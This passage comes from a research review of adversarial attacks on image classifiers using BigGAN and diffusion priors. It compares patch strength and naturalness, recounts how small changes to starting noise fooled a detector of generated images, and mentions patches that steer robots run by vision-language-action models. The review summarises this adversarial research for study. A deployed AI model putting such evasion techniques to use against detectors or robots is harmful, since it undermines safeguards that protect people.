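| YOLOv3tiny | 10.0% | 8.3% | 64.0% |
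| YOLOv4 | 22.6% | 14.5% | 93.0% |
| YOLOv4tiny | 8.7% | 8.5% | 86.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.5% | 37.8% | 64.0% |

For YOLOv4tiny, the 0.2-point difference in strength is far smaller than the variation between Hu and colleagues' own starting vectors. When Lin and colleagues tried the YOLOv4tiny patches on nine detectors, the GAN patch was slightly stronger on average. It lowered the average mAP to 37.0%, compared with 38.4% for the diffusion patch. It was also stronger on a second set of photographs, at 0.5% compared with 2.4%. Another diffusion patch reached an average of 32.4% on the nine detectors, but it had been trained on all of them.

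The evidence that diffusion patches look more natural is stronger, although the size of the difference is uncertain. In Lin and colleagues' study of 114 people, 69% of ratings for the diffusion patches were "natural", compared with 14% for Hu and colleagues' patches. But in Hu and colleagues' study, most people had called the printed examples natural. Lin and colleagues first showed people examples of what they meant by "naturalistic", which may have changed the standard people used. Both teams were testing their own method, so the direct preferences in the table are probably more useful than either set of ratings.

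The text description helped considerably to keep the patch looking natural. When Lin and colleagues used it to create the starting picture but not during the search, the patch was about as strong, with an mAP of 8.2%, but no longer looked natural.

### Which of BigGAN's limits remain

Diffusion models ease the problem of coverage. Before any attack, Dai and colleagues measured a recall of 0.73 for their diffusion model and 0.21 for BigGAN. Recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes. Heavy truncation would lower BigGAN's recall, so its settings may explain part of the gap. Coverage is still incomplete, as Ravuri and colleagues' test on butterflies showed.

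With text descriptions, the attacker also isn't limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For example, Lin and colleagues made a patch from the word "princess", which BigGAN has no class for. Someone testing a classifier on overturned buses could ask for images of them, though the diffusion model might draw them badly.

Like a BigGAN class, a description does not guarantee an image's true label. Mixed guidance such as "goldfish and volcano" makes the label less certain, because the picture may show both. Collins and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, so their success rates have the same weakness as unchecked BigGAN results. The diffusion attacks in Fazlija and colleagues' study also failed to pass as real photographs.

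A failed search is still weak evidence of robustness, because the optimiser can miss errors. Searching a diffusion model, with thousands of variables and many denoising steps, may even be harder than searching BigGAN, with 128 variables and a single pass.

### Discriminators in diffusion models

Diffusion training doesn't need a discriminator, but researchers have added them for other purposes. Recall that the ideal discriminator gives the ratio of real to generated density. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

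$$\nabla \log p_{\text{data}}(x) = \nabla \log p_G(x) + \nabla \log \frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}.$$

A diffusion model estimates the first term on the right at each noise level, and the second term corrects the model's errors. In *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply this correction by training a discriminator on noisy real and generated images and adding its gradient at each denoising step.

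Discriminators also help make diffusion faster. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) use one to train a model that needs only one to four steps. An attacker could backpropagate through such a model with almost as little computation as through BigGAN. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose latent space *Latent Transfer Attack* searches, was also trained with a discriminator.

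The attacks by Dai, Collins, Lin, Chen and their colleagues have no discriminator term. Adding one would again risk the attack fooling the discriminator instead of improving the image. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) found that small changes to a diffusion model's starting noise could fool a network trained to recognise generated images. In a test with 200 random starting points, the successful noise vectors were not visibly separate from ordinary ones in a three-dimensional plot. Such a plot can hide subtle differences, but the result suggests that keeping the noise ordinary would not protect a frozen discriminator.

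### What researchers use now

Alotaibi and Ahmed list 18 papers that use diffusion to attack image classifiers, published steadily from 2023 to May 2026, and 10 that attack vision-language models, which take both images and text. Their survey selected work on diffusion, so it shows that this approach is well established but doesn't show what share of all attacks use it.

The classifiers under attack are often older than the generators. *ScoreAdv* (2025) tests ten classifiers, including ResNet50, Inception-v3 and several transformers. The newest design, ConvNeXt, dates from 2022. Work on other kinds of model is more recent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a diffusion prior to make natural-looking patches that steer robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. The similarly named *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to protect against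 vision-language models working out where a photograph was taken.

Some adversarial attacks still use GANs. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) searches the latent space of a conditional GAN by keeping and varying the most successful candidates. BigGAN still has practical advantages here. It generates each candidate in one pass, its latent space is small, and its layers give separate control over coarse and fine features, as Dunn and colleagues showed. Its training also produces a discriminator. Diffusion models also have internal activations that can be edited, but the same network runs at every step, so changing one layer can affect the image many times.

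### BigGAN as a test of agreement with people

BigGAN is the main prior, and not merely a baseline, in Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They looked for pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, then asked people which was right. If the classifiers are $f$ and $g$ and their assigned classes are $A$ and $B$, the search minimises

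$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x).$$

The search adjusts the 128 entries of BigGAN-deep's latent vector and two scores that set the mixture of classes $A$ and $B$, for a total of 130 numbers. If the latent vector's norm exceeds 11.5, the search shrinks the vector to that length, so its norm stays no larger than that of a typical draw.

The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients. It tries 22 candidates per round and learns which combinations of changes work, for up to 500 rounds, so one search can require 11,000 images. A diffusion model that takes 200 steps per image would need at least 2.2 million passes through the network to generate them. CMA-ES also keeps a matrix with an entry for every pair of variables. That matrix has 16,900 entries for 130 variables, but it would have about 268 million for Stable Diffusion's 16,384.

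Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures from eight classes, including lions, race cars and container ships, and collected ten human judgements on each. Four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made to target them, while a participant's answer matched the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The average is about 50% by design, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and so each human judgement agrees with exactly one of them. The design did not force all four classifiers to score about the same. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it could have scored about 86% while the others fell below half.

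Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted pixel attacks better did not clearly agree with people more often, though 17 classifiers may be too few to show such a trend.

This experiment partly avoids the label problem because people, not the generator, supply the labels. Mixing two classes can produce hybrids, and Reznik and colleagues say their images don't necessarily look natural. Participants had to choose one of the two classes even if they saw neither, so agreement doesn't prove that a picture clearly showed either. But the four targeted classifiers did no better than chance even on the answers people marked "certain", so confusing pictures alone can't explain why the classifiers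 disagreed with people.
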